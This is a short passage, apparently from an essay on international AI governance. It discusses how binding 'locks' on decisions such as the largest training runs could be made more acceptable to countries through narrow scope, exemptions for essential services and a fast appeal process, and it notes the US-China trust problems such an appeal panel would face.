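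Designers can also make strong locks less frightening by making them less likely to hold at the wrong time. They could lock only a few decisions, such as the largest training runs, and exempt essential services. They could also add a fast appeal. If it corrected four out of five wrongful refusals before they did any harm, the expected loss under the unbreakable lock would fall from 5 to 1 a year, and the country in the example would join. But it would have to trust the states hearing the appeal to rule in its favor when it was right. The United States might not trust a panel that China had helped to choose, and China might not trust a panel of American allies.
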